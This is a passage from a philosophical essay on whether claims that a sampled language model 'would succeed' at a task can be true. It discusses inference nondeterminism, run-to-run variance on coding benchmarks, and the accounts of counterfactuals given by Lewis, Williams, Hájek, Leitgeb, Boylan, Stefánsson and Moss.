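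In *Unspecific antecedents*, Schwarz rejects the principle. Suppose Bob takes a medicine that reacts with alcohol, and someone says he would have a reaction if he drank wine. A listener may take this to cover every kind of wine, and the claim then looks wrong when somebody mentions de-alcoholised wine. Schwarz argues that the general claim does not entail the claims about specific kinds of wine. Those are implicatures, which a listener can reasonably infer from what the speaker chose to say.

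He has two main pieces of evidence. First, the inference sometimes plainly fails. Even if Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined either the Allies or the Axis in the Second World War, it does not follow that it would have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies. Second, the inference fails under negation. If "rain or snow would have stopped the match" entailed "rain would have stopped the match", then anyone who denied the second claim would have to deny the first. But someone can think that rain would not have stopped the match without concluding that rain or snow would not have.

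Schwarz's reply may save the claim about Bob, but it does little to support the claim that the model would succeed. He notes that if the specific cases are all equally close to the actual world, the closest-worlds theory itself requires the consequent to hold in every one of them. De-alcoholised wine may be a remote possibility for Bob, but a run with seed 8 is no more remote than a run with seed 7 unless something about the actual situation favours one of them. For example, the generator on an idle server might already be in a certain state that a request would not change. The closest runs would then all start from that state and end the same way.

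### Temperature zero without repeatable answers

The developer could avoid seeds by setting the temperature to zero. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the prompt and the model should fix the answer, but in practice the answer often still varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, explains why.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round results that don't fit, so the order of addition can affect a total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

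Many people blame the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models, on the theory that their many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order. But Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The order changes for a different reason:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
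2. For each request, the model has to compute many long sums.
3. In a large batch, there is enough work for each core to handle whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results.
4. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition. The rounding comes out differently, and so do the logits, very slightly.
5. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, this small change can put the other one first. Greedy decoding then picks a different token, and the rest of the answer builds on it.

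The server as a whole is deterministic, because the same set of requests always produces the same answers. But no user controls or sees what other people are sending, so the system is unpredictable when described at the level of a single user's requests, even with no random number generator involved.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the GPU routines, known as kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.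 With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions.

### Different results on the same coding task

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so different wording need not mean a different chance of success. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured success directly on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where automated tests decide whether a fix works. The study combined three open models with two scaffolds, which are programs that let a model run commands and edit files. Each combination ran through all 500 tasks ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommended and ten times at temperature zero, for 60,000 attempts in total.

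The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
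| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination and temperature. Temperature zero did not reduce the spread in any row. The spread was larger in some rows, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature zero makes results less stable. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

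Lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out in an average over 500 tasks, so a spread of one or two points can reflect much larger variation on individual tasks. Assuming the tasks vary independently, Devstral-2's spread of 1.6 points at temperature zero implies that each task varies, on average, as much as one that the model solves 85 percent of the time. For many tasks, then, whether the model would succeed has no stable answer even at temperature zero.

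Bjarnason and colleagues trace one such case. Qwen3-32B attempted the same issue in Django, a web framework, twice at temperature zero. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

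The study does not separate batch effects from other causes, such as variation in the tools and the environment, so we can't tell how much of the spread comes from rounding. The models tested are also weaker than the best current ones, and results can vary less when a model solves nearly every task. But for the conditional about the bug, the cause matters less than the fact that the same request at temperature zero can succeed once and fail the next time.

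### Fixes since 2025

Engineers have made repeatable answers much easier to get. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, cut the slowdown that repeatability causes from about 61.5 percent to about 34 percent, and exact repetition is now a "tractable engineering problem". vLLM, a rival program, offers the same feature, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes as still in beta.

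Making one user's answer repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch must use slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56 percent in its test. It proposes generating text quickly, checking it and redoing the parts that do not match, so that only the requests that need repeatability require the extra computation.

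Someone who runs their own server can therefore get repeatable answers, with some drawbacks, but customers of hosted models usually cannot. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, found that hosted services do not guarantee determinism. According to Anthropic's documentation, which the paper quotes, results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that batch effects shift the token probabilities themselves, so they also matter at higher temperatures. Suppose the stretch for "loop" ends at 0.665 in one batch and at 0.664 in another. With the same seed, a draw of 0.6645 then yields "loop" in the first batch and "index" in the second. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) saw large effects of this general kind in image generators. Exact replays gave identical images, but for one model,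 Emu3.5, all 100 images changed when the model generated them in a batch instead of alone. Changing the GPU type had effects of a similar size.

### Which "would" claims survive

The deterministic reply works best for a claim about one fully described run. Suppose the developer names the model, the exact prompt, the settings, the seed, the software and the hardware, and uses batch-invariant kernels. If that run produces a working patch, then "it would succeed if someone ran it in exactly this way" is as secure as "I would come down if I jumped". Hájek would still call both false, since a stray particle could flip a bit in memory, but few people would share his worry. At temperature zero with these kernels, the developer does not need to name a seed.

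The reply also applies to a looser claim about an idle server: "If someone sent this prompt now, it would succeed." Because the server's generator is already in a definite state, the claim is either true or false, but the developer usually cannot tell which without running the model, and the answer may change after the next request.

Developers usually claim that the model would repair the bug if someone asked it to. That claim covers every wording of the request, every seed and every server load. Even with the better wording, the 0.9 model fails on about a tenth of the seeds, and those runs are no more far-fetched than the successful ones.

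## Keeping "would succeed" by discounting unlikely failures

People who say that a model would repair a bug rarely mean that it could not fail. Several philosophers give "would" truth conditions that allow for this, so that the claim can be true of a model that has some chance of failing. They disagree about which failures to discount. David Lewis and his followers discount outlandish failures, contextualists discount those that speakers can properly ignore in a given conversation, and Hannes Leitgeb discounts those with a small enough chance.

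These accounts can be tested on both the 0.9 model and the near-certain model, which has a 0.999999 chance of repairing the bug. The near-certain model fails about once in a million runs, and its failures are as ordinary as those of the 0.9 model.

### Remarkable coincidences

On Lewis's condition, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds at all the closest antecedent-worlds, so a lot depends on what makes a world close. Kit Fine pressed this point with a case about President Nixon. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. But a world where the mechanism fails and life goes on is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranking of what matters, from most to least important:

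1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Maximise the region of space and time that exactly matches the actual world.
3. Avoid small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

An approximate return to normal life now counts for almost nothing. An exact return would require a big violation of the laws of nature, because it would have to erase every trace of the button press.

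This answer fails if the laws are chancy. In *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, Williams (2007) imagines walking along a cliff one day and playing football the next. If he had thrown himself off the cliff, his particles could, with extremely low probability, have moved in a way that restored everything by morning. That would break no chancy law, and the resulting history would match actual history almost perfectly. The ranking therefore implies that if he had thrown himself off the cliff, he would have played football the next day.

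Lewis responded that an event like this, though lawful, is a quasi-miracle, and that quasi-miracles make a world more distant. For Lewis, an improbable event is a quasi-miracle only if its outcomes "seem to conspire to produce a pattern". Ten million heads in a row meets this condition, even though it is no less probable than any other exact sequence of ten million coin tosses.

This protects many everyday claims from freak possibilities, such as a dropped plate flying off sideways. It does little for claims about a language model, because a wrong patch is rarely remarkable. When the near-certain model fails, it may shorten the loop by two steps instead of one, which is improbable for this model but not remarkable. Worlds with such failures therefore stay among the closest, and "it would succeed" is false of the near-certain model as well as the 0.9 model. Lewis could discount a run that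 answered the request with a flawless sonnet, but customers worry about ordinary wrong patches.

John Hawthorne raised four objections to quasi-miracles, which Williams assesses. In one, a monkey's brain state gives it a 20 percent chance of typing a readable dissertation if it starts to type. It could do so in a vast number of exact ways, down to the timing of each keystroke. Each is very improbable and remarkable, so each is a quasi-miracle. Lewis's account then implies that the monkey would type junk. The same conclusion follows even if the chance of a dissertation is close to 1. This matters for AI because people find impressive successes remarkable. If a model had a 0.9 chance of proving a famous conjecture, the account would still imply that it would fail.

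A defender of Lewis can say that an event is remarkable only if it would surprise an ideal observer who knew all the relevant facts, including the chances. But this condition itself uses "would", which the theory is supposed to explain, and Williams considers that a significant drawback.

Hawthorne's second objection is that the actual world is full of remarkable coincidences. For example, the Sun and the Moon look the same size from Earth. If quasi-miracles make a world less similar to ours, then had someone moved a leg slightly a moment ago, the future would have contained fewer remarkable coincidences than the past. It is also unclear why a lack of coincidences should make a world more similar to ours.

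The third objection uses agglomeration. If enough fair coins were tossed a million times each, at least one would probably land heads every time. For any particular coin, a million heads is a quasi-miracle, so Lewis's account implies that this coin would not land heads every time. By agglomeration, none of the coins would, even though at least one probably would.

Williams thinks Lewis can answer only the fourth objection. The objection is that Lewis's account excludes the outcome "all heads or all tails" but leaves open a particular jumbled sequence of tosses, which is only half as likely. Williams replies that a true "would" claim can favour an unlikely outcome, because this happens whenever an unlikely outcome actually occurs. If someone tosses two dice and they land on double one, then "if someone tossed them, they would land on double one" is true, although the chance was 1 in 36.

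### Typical outcomes

Williams replaces remarkableness with typicality. Roughly, an outcome is typical if it has the simple properties that were very likely beforehand. In a typical long series of fair tosses, about half the results are heads, and heads-tails-heads turns up about as often as tails-heads-tails. Williams builds on work by the philosopher Adam Elga and on a mathematical theory of randomness by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir. He argues that typicality is an objective feature of a pattern of events and does not depend on what surprises anyone. His revised ranking gives first priority to a world as a whole being typical under the actual laws, and third priority to avoiding small, local atypicalities.

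The monkey and the coins are no longer problems. A dissertation is not atypical when its chance is 20 percent. If someone tossed a single coin a million times, all heads would be atypical, so the coin would not land heads every time. But if someone tossed every coin in the enormous collection a million times, an all-heads series would be expected somewhere, and it could come from any of the coins. It is then false of each coin that it would not land heads every time, so agglomeration has no true premises to combine.

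Failing one run in ten is typical for the 0.9 model, so "it would succeed" is still false. Before a single run, the near-certain model has a 0.999999 chance of success, so a failure is a good candidate for an atypical event. Williams may not be able to count it as one, because he suggests describing the simple properties in the vocabulary of basic physics, where "passes the tests" is far from simple. But "falls to the floor" is not simple either, and he still treats a plate that flies off sideways as atypical. So he can probably say that the near-certain model would succeed.

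But he can say this only of a single run. If someone ran the near-certain model ten million times, it would fail ten times on average, and the chance of no failures would be about 0.00005. Typical worlds would then contain a few failures, and any given run could be one of them. So it would be true that the model would succeed if run once, but false that it would succeed on the 400th run if run ten million times. A customer who plans to run the model many times therefore cannot rely on the claim about one run.

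Williams notices a related difficulty. Suppose the near-certain model already handles ten million requests a day. One more failure would not make the world as a whole any less typical, so a failure on the run under discussion would seem as close as a failure somewhere else. He therefore gives local atypicalities more weight when they occur at the place and time the speakers have in mind. This restores "it would succeed", but it makes closeness depend partly on what the speakers are discussing.

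### Where similarity and chance pull apart

Hájek objects to any theory on which only the closest worlds matter. A world that is not among the closest could still have some chance of being actual if the antecedent were true. The theory implies that this world would not be actual, but Hájek sees nothing that could rule it out.

He also argues that quasi-miracles support the gambler's fallacy. Suppose 19 heads in a row is not a quasi-miracle but 20 heads is. Then if a coin landed heads on its first 19 tosses, it would not land heads on the 20th, as if the earlier tosses affected it. The result is even worse for the 0.9 model. Suppose an unbroken run of successes becomes a quasi-miracle once its chance falls below one in a million. The chance of 131 successes in a row is just above that threshold, and the chance of 132 is just below. So if the model succeeded 131 times in a row, it would fail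 the next time, even though its chance of success is still 0.9.

Williams (2010), in *Chancy counterfactuals, redux*, answers a similar argument from Dylan Dodd by saying that typicality is vague. No particular number of heads or successes marks the boundary, so no particular claim of this form is true. On standard logic there must still be some such number, but Williams thinks this oddity comes from vagueness in general, just as there must be some number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap. This removes the figure of 131, but the main difficulty remains, because we would still have to accept that after some number of successes the model would fail on its next run, even though its chance of success never changes.

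Williams concedes a more general point. It seems that nobody should be more confident in a counterfactual than in the chance it describes:

P(if A, would C) ≤ Σ_w P(w) × ch_w(C | A)

The right-hand side is a person's average estimate of the chance of C given A, weighted by how likely they think each possible world w is. If an evaluator thinks a model's success chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7, they should be at most 0.8 confident that it would succeed. The accounts of Lewis and Williams break this rule. Suppose a coin were tossed a billion times and the result were either a certain jumbled sequence, all heads, or all tails. On both accounts, we could be certain that the result would be the jumbled sequence, although its chance would be only 1 in 3. Williams grants that the rule is intuitive and would be useful, since asserting a counterfactual would then give information about chances,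 but he rejects it because he thinks it causes other problems. Customers still have a good reason to want the rule, because they use claims about what a model would do as a guide to how often it succeeds.

Hájek also objects to Lewis's second priority, which Williams keeps. Suppose you did not click your fingers last year. The later the imagined click, the longer the exact match with actual history. The priority therefore implies that if you had clicked them, you would have done it at the last possible moment, at midnight on New Year's Eve. Now suppose a provider replaced a weak model with a strong one on 31 December, and nobody sent the service the bug all year. By the same reasoning, if someone had sent the bug that year, the strong model would have handled the request. No evaluator would accept this as an assessment of the service's performance that year.

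One of his arguments targets typicality itself. He divides the universe into small regions and says that, on Williams's account, nothing atypical would happen in the first region, or the second, or any other. By agglomeration, nothing atypical would happen anywhere, which would itself be very atypical. Williams can reply, as he did for the coins, that the closest worlds contain some local oddities, in different places, and that only the region under discussion is guaranteed to have none. The argument works only if the speakers change the region under discussion at every step.

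### Failures that nobody has raised

Contextualists give this dependence on the conversation a much larger role. Someone who says "everyone is here" usually means everyone they were expecting, and the sentence can be true although billions of people are elsewhere. Jonathan Ichikawa similarly argues that "it would succeed" covers all the possibilities that matter in the conversation, and that speakers can properly ignore the rest. Karen Lewis also holds that relevance to the conversation helps determine which worlds count. "The vase would break if you dropped it" can be true until somebody points out that the vase might quantum-tunnel safely through the floor. Worlds where that happens then count, so the claim is no longer true.

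This explains why "it would succeed" and "it might fail" sound contradictory. Mentioning the possible failure makes it relevant, so the two sentences are never true together in the same conversation. Agglomeration also remains valid within a single conversation. A developer may be able to ignore possible failure on any one of the 299 benchmark tasks when discussing that task alone, but cannot properly ignore all the possible failures when discussing the whole benchmark.

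Contextualism does little to support the claim that the 0.9 model would succeed, because a customer can hardly ignore a failure that happens on one run in ten. On this view, the same claim about the near-certain model is true in most everyday conversations, until somebody mentions its failures. Developers cannot make the claim true just by not mentioning them, since contextualists require that the ignoring be proper. But it is hard to say how large a risk has to be, or how much has to depend on it, before ignoring it becomes improper.

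Alexander Sandgren and Katie Steele connect the standard to fields of inquiry. Each science has its own subject matter, and its generalisations are implicitly restricted to circumstances that fit it. Someone discussing crockery can leave out quantum tunnelling because it belongs to a different science. On this view, a developer could ignore a stray particle that flips a bit in memory, but it is less clear that they could ignore a bad sample. Anyone who describes the model in terms of its prompt and temperature is describing a system that samples, so even a one-in-a-million wrong patch is part of the subject matter.

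Contextualism creates a problem for evaluation reports because their purpose is to discuss failures. They give a failure rate, describe typical errors and often list the failed tasks. This makes failures relevant, so "the model would succeed" is false in the report, or at least no longer acceptable. If a salesperson copies the sentence into a brochure that does not mention failures, it may become true again, although the model has not changed. A claim that evaluators pass on to customers and regulators should not depend on the surrounding text.

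Hájek explains the same shift without supposing that the claim's truth changes. If 98 people came to a party, we might let "there were 100 people" pass, but not "there were exactly 100 people", because the word "exactly" makes us stricter. Similarly, mentioning a possible failure makes us less willing to accept a claim that was false all along. He also thinks contextualists defend less of what we ordinarily believe than they promise, because ordinary speakers take it to be simply true that a dropped plate would fall, not true relative to a conversation.

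Contextualists can reply that speakers often overlook this kind of dependence. People who call a road flat seldom notice that a surveyor would need a stricter standard. The reply is fair, but the dispute matters little for a report that lists failures. Evaluators should not make the plain "would" claim in such a report, because it is false there whether it was false all along or became false when the report mentioned the failures.

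### Very high chances

Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, works directly with chances. His condition for truth looks the same as Hájek's: the chance of the consequent given the antecedent must be 1. He adds a separate condition for approximate truth:

A counterfactual with antecedent A and consequent C is approximately true to degree 1 − α at a world w exactly when ch_w(C | A) ≥ 1 − α

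Here α is a fixed number, at least 0 and less than one half. Leitgeb treats conditional chance as basic instead of defining it by the usual formula, which divides the chance of A and C together by the chance of A. That formula gives 0 divided by 0 if A did not happen and its chance is now 0. On Leitgeb's approach, the chance that the model would have succeeded yesterday can still be 0.9, even though nobody ran it.

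Unlike Hájek, Leitgeb allows a chance of 1 in the truth condition to mean either exactly 1 or "very high", in a deliberately vague sense. He justifies the second reading in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B* (2012) with a theorem that a conditional chance can be represented as the limit of a sequence of ordinary probabilities. These may approach 1 without reaching it, as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on do. The counterfactual is then true even though every probability in the sequence leaves some chance of failure.

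This is much stricter than "very high" suggests. If the chance falls short of 1 by any ordinary positive amount, Leitgeb counts the counterfactual as definitely false, though it may still be approximately true. The near-certain model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so for him "it would succeed" is false.

| Chance of success | Is "it would succeed" true? | Is it approximately true for α = 0.05? |
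|---|---|---|
| 1, exactly or in the limit | Yes | Yes |
| 0.999999 | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | No | No |

The 0.9 model qualifies as approximately true only if α is at least 0.1.

This strictness preserves agglomeration. Suppose the chances of C and D both approach 1, and each falls short by at most 1/n at step n. The chance of getting both then falls short by at most 2/n, which also shrinks to zero. Agglomeration fails with a fixed threshold, as it did for the 299 benchmark tasks, so it is valid for truth but not for approximate truth.

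Leitgeb applies this to Hájek's lottery with 1,000,001 tickets. Since agglomeration is valid for truth, the claims that each ticket would lose cannot all be true. He gives three replies:

- Perhaps all these claims really are false, and people would admit it if someone pressed them on one ticket after another.
- Perhaps lotteries are unusual because their chances are exact. The chance that a dropped plate falls may be vague, so that "very high" is the most accurate description of it.
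- Even if all chances are exact, counterfactuals are still useful summaries, and we can keep track of the error when we reason with them.

The second reply does not support the claim that a near-certain model "would succeed". Once the prompt and settings are fixed, the model's token probabilities are exact numbers, so its case is more like the lottery than the plate. A loosely worded request may leave the overall chance of success vague, but all the values it could take are clearly below 1.

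The third reply is more useful and relies on a result by the logician Ernest Adams. A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus its chance, and the uncertainty of a valid conclusion is never more than the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If a model has a 0.99 chance of success on each of ten tasks, its chance of success on all ten is at least 0.9, whether or not the tasks are independent. For 299 tasks at 0.99 each, the uncertainties add up to 2.99, so the rule guarantees nothing. For the near-certain model, with the same high chance on each of 299 tasks, the rule guarantees at least a 0.9997 chance of success on all of them.

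The most serious objection is that Leitgeb's theory makes "would" too weak in another way. It does not let us infer that the model succeeds from the premises that it would succeed if someone ran it and that someone runs it. The counterfactual describes the chances, and an actual failure may be an exception to them. Leitgeb admits that this inference is a lot to give up. He shows that requiring every world to give itself a positive probability would restore it, but he finds the requirement artificial and does not adopt it. However, his theory avoids the problem of the lucky model, as Hájek's does.

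Leitgeb also distinguishes two ways of betting that the model would succeed. The first bet is cancelled if nobody runs the model and otherwise depends on the result. Someone who knows that the chance of success is 0.9 should regard odds of nine to one on success as fair. The second bet is that the model's chance of success is very high in Leitgeb's sense, and the same person should expect to lose it because 0.9 is not high enough. This helps to explain why people can be 90 percent confident when they say "it would succeed", although the claim is false on his definition.

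Leitgeb is proposing what the truth conditions of counterfactuals ought to be, not analyzing what people ordinarily mean by them, and he sees no real contradiction with Hájek's view of ordinary usage. They agree that "it would succeed", said of the near-certain model, is false but approximately true.

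## Keeping "would succeed" without a settled outcome

People do not usually think that a chance of failure makes a claim about the future false. Suppose an engineer has arranged for the 0.9 model to work on the bug at nine tonight, and she predicts that it will succeed. If the patch works, her prediction was true, even though the chance of failure made it uncertain at the time.

Several philosophers treat "would" the same way. A claim is settled when its chance is 1 or 0, and unsettled when its chance is in between. On their view, "if someone ran the 0.9 model, it would succeed" is unsettled but may still be true.

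Hájek thinks the comparison fails because claims about the future "all face their moment of reckoning", as Kocurek quotes him. Tonight's run will show whether the engineer was right, but if nobody ever runs the model, we will never find out. Kocurek accepts this difference but doubts that we are therefore wrong to think there is a fact about how an unflipped coin would land. The difference explains why we can check predictions but not claims about runs that never take place. But a claim can be true even if nobody can check it, so Hájek needs a further reason for calling the "would" claim false.

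### From "would" to "will"

In *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, Boylan argues that anyone sceptical about "would" must also be sceptical about the future. His argument uses very slightly chancy events that we ordinarily claim to know about. Suppose the near-certain model will work on the bug tonight, on either server A or server B. The engineer doesn't know which one, but she believes she knows that the model will succeed.

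1. "If it runs on server A, it will succeed, but if it runs on server A, there is a chance it will fail" sounds as bad as the same sentence with "would". If that is a reason to think that chance makes "would" conditionals false, it is an equally good reason in the case of "will". So "if it runs on server A, it will succeed" is false, and the engineer does not know it.
2. Someone who knows that a card is a club or a heart, and who leaves open that it is not a club, knows that if it isn't a club, it's a heart. In general, a person who knows "either not A, or C" and leaves A open also knows "if A, then C". Boylan calls this the Qualitative Thesis.
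3. The engineer leaves open that the model will run on server A, and she does not know the conditional. So she does not know that either the model won't run on server A or it will succeed.
4. That "either/or" claim follows from "the model will succeed". So she does not know that the model will succeed.

By the same reasoning, a commuter who leaves work at five and takes one of two half-hour routes does not know that she will be home at half past five.

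A sceptic could accept "will" conditionals and reject only "would" conditionals. Boylan replies that our knowledge of the two goes together. It is odd to say "I know the plate will smash if you drop it, but I don't know whether it would smash if you dropped it". And if someone knows that the plate will smash if anyone drops it at two o'clock, and nobody does, they will normally claim afterwards to know that it would have smashed.

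There are exceptions. Suppose we know that either the butler or the gardener is going to try to murder the Count, but not which. We then know that if the butler doesn't try, the gardener will. But if the butler does try, it doesn't follow that the gardener would have tried if the butler hadn't. Boylan answers that we only have evidence that one of the two is guilty, and neither man's action depends on the other's. Our knowledge about plates, by contrast, is based on how dropping a plate affects it.

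Boylan's argument works best for plates and commuters. A sceptic is right to deny that anyone knows the 0.9 model will succeed tonight. The near-certain model is harder to judge, because its known failure rate makes each run resemble a lottery ticket, and many people deny that they know their own ticket will lose. So Boylan gives a good reason to doubt the general rule that any chance of failure makes a "would" claim false, but he does not show that anyone knows what a sampled model would do.

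### Facts about runs that never happen

According to Stefánsson, if "it would succeed" is true of a run that never takes place, "counterfacts" make it true. These are basic facts about what would have happened, and facts about what actually happens do not determine them.

One of Stefánsson's examples is about the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. It seems that nothing we could discover would tell us whether both would have been French if they had been compatriots. Yet he finds it compelling that either both would have been French or they would not both have been, as conditional excluded middle requires. With counterfacts, he can hold that one of these claims is true even though no ordinary fact makes it true.

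In his formal model, a complete possibility for a single supposition consists of two worlds. One represents what actually happens, and the other represents what would happen under the supposition. If nobody runs the 0.9 model on the bug, there are two kinds of possibility:

| What actually happens | What would happen if someone ran the model | Is "it would succeed" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs it | The patch works | Yes |
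| Nobody runs it | The patch fails | No |

The weights, prompt, temperature and every other ordinary fact can be the same in both rows. Stefánsson therefore rejects Humean supervenience, the thesis that all truths depend on facts about what is actually the case. He also accepts that there is a fact about exactly how a supposition would have come true. For the model, that fact would include which random numbers the sampler would have drawn, so his view also answers Hájek's argument from unspecific antecedents.

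Hájek (2016), in *Contra Counterfacts*, points out that on this view there is an exact number of times a coin would land heads if he tossed it 1,000 times, and an exact age to which Kennedy would have lived if Oswald had not killed him. There would also be an exact number of times the 0.9 model would succeed in 1,000 runs that nobody makes, although even the most likely number, 900, has a chance of only about 0.04. Hájek objects that the view needs a separate basic fact for every supposition anyone could make.

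He also explains why the view is tempting. If someone ran the model 1,000 times, there would certainly be some number of successes. It does not follow that there is a particular number such that the model would succeed exactly that many times. David Lewis can accept the first claim and deny the second, because the number of successes can vary among the closest worlds.

Hájek further argues that counterfacts lead to a worse kind of scepticism than his own, since it is hard to see how we could know anything about them. Stefánsson replies that evidence about chances is also evidence about counterfacts. He relies on a version of a rule that he names after the philosopher Brian Skyrms:

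Cr(if A, would C) = Σ_i Cr(CH_i) × Ch_i(C | A)

Here Cr is a person's credence, or degree of belief, and CH_i is the hypothesis that the function Ch_i gives the true chances. The right-hand side is again the person's average estimate of the chance of C given A. Lewis's and Williams's accounts allow confidence in a counterfactual to exceed this average, but Stefánsson holds that the two should be equal. On this view, an evaluator who has seen a model succeed in about 90 of every 100 runs, and therefore puts the chance at 0.9, should be 90 percent confident that the model would have succeeded on a run that never took place.

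This explains how repeated runs can be evidence for a "would" claim, but only if counterfacts are connected to chances in the way the rule requires. Stefánsson derives the connection from further assumptions about rational belief, and concedes that this explanation may not be satisfying. If counterfacts are basic, it is unclear why they should match the chances so well.

Boylan prefers a version of Stalnaker's theory in which an antecedent-world is selected at random for each world. He suggests that the selection may be vague, in which case we don't need a basic fact about which world is the right one. This view assumes less, but it also gives less support to the claim that "it would succeed" is true. If the model succeeds on some acceptable selections and fails on others, then "it would either succeed or fail" is true on all of them, but neither "it would succeed" nor "it would fail" is.

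### Why nobody can properly say both

If "it would succeed" can be true of the 0.9 model, we need to explain why adding "but it might fail" sounds so bad. DeRose and Moss, who deny that the two claims are inconsistent, say the problem is in asserting them together.

Hannikainen (2011), in *Might-counterfactuals and the principle of conditional excluded middle*, sets out DeRose's explanation. Someone who asserts "it would succeed" presents herself as knowing it. On DeRose's reading, "it might fail" means that, for all she knows, it would fail. Both claims can be true, but a speaker who asserts them together presents herself as knowing something she admits she doesn't know. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong for a similar reason, even though it can be true.

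Stefánsson doubts that "might" is only about what the speaker knows. Quantum mechanics allows a dropped plate to fly off sideways, regardless of what anyone knows. Similarly, the 0.9 model might fail because of how it samples, unless something such as a fixed seed settles the outcome. Stefánsson therefore takes "it might fail" to mean that the ordinary facts do not determine that it would succeed. He agrees with DeRose that people should assert only what they know, and adds that mentioning a possible failure can raise the level of confidence that knowledge requires. After someone says "it might fail", a speaker may no longer count as knowing that the model would succeed, even if it would.

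In *Subjunctive Credences and Semantic Humility*, Moss (2013) notes that the natural answer to "Would this fair coin have landed heads if you had flipped it?" is "I don't know". Answering "no" suggests that you know something special about the coin, such as that neither side is heads. But Hájek thinks it is false that the coin would have landed heads, so on his view "no" should be a good answer. Moss concludes that a theory of meaning should specify what it takes for a "would" claim to be true without settling which chancy ones are true. She calls this semantic humility.

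Hájek finds it acceptable to say "It's not the case that the coin WOULD have landed heads". Moss replies that stressing a word can change what a sentence means or hide one of its readings. With the stress, the sentence seems to deny only that heads was guaranteed. This reply is convincing, but the stressed reading still matters in practice. A customer who asks, with the same stress, whether the model *would* repair the bug may well be asking for a guarantee, and then the right answer is "no".

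Moss also compares two claims about the past. If you hear that someone dropped a fragile plate yesterday, you can usually say "that plate broke". But if you hear that someone flipped a fair coin a million times, "that coin landed heads at least once" sounds overconfident, even though it is almost certainly true. This is because mentioning a million flips makes us think of the unlikely case where they all land tails, just as mentioning a lottery ticket makes us think of the unlikely win. Neither claim is a conditional, so the problem isn't specific to "would".

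A sampled model is more like the coin than the plate in this respect, because anyone who knows its temperature and its measured success rate is already thinking about failures. So even if it is true that the model would succeed, an evaluator will rarely be able to say so without qualification.

### A dilemma about chance

Kocurek agrees that chance does not make "would" claims false, but he first tries to show that the premises of the sceptical argument cause trouble for everyone who accepts them. The premises are Chance Ensures Could (an outcome that would have some chance of happening could happen) and clash. He adds two rules that seem harmless:

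- **Distribution.** If A and B were both the case, then A would be the case and B would be the case, provided that A and B are jointly possible.
- **Could-Closure.** If C entails D, then "if A, could C" entails "if A, could D". For example, if I could fall and break my leg if I jumped, then I could break my leg if I jumped.

Can something be true while it still has some chance of being false? For example, could it be true that tonight's run will succeed *and* that there is still a chance it won't?

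Suppose a run could be going to succeed while there was still a chance of failure. If that were so, then by Distribution, the run would succeed and there would be a chance of failure. By Chance Ensures Could, it could fail. But by Clash, it can't be true both that the run would succeed and that it could fail, so the supposition leads to a contradiction.

Suppose instead that "the run succeeds" entails "the run has no chance of failing". If someone ran the 0.9 model, it would have some chance of success, so by Chance Ensures Could, it could succeed. By Could-Closure, it could then have no chance of failing. But it *would* have a 0.1 chance of failing, and by Clash, these cannot both be true. So no model could have both a chance of success and a chance of failure if someone ran it.

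Together, these results imply that every chance is 0 or 1. Kocurek calls this a triviality result because the principles were supposed to describe a world with intermediate chances. The result is especially awkward for Hájek, who holds that people can get by with false "would" claims because nearby claims such as "it would have a 0.9 chance of success" are true. If nothing could have an intermediate chance, those claims would be false too.

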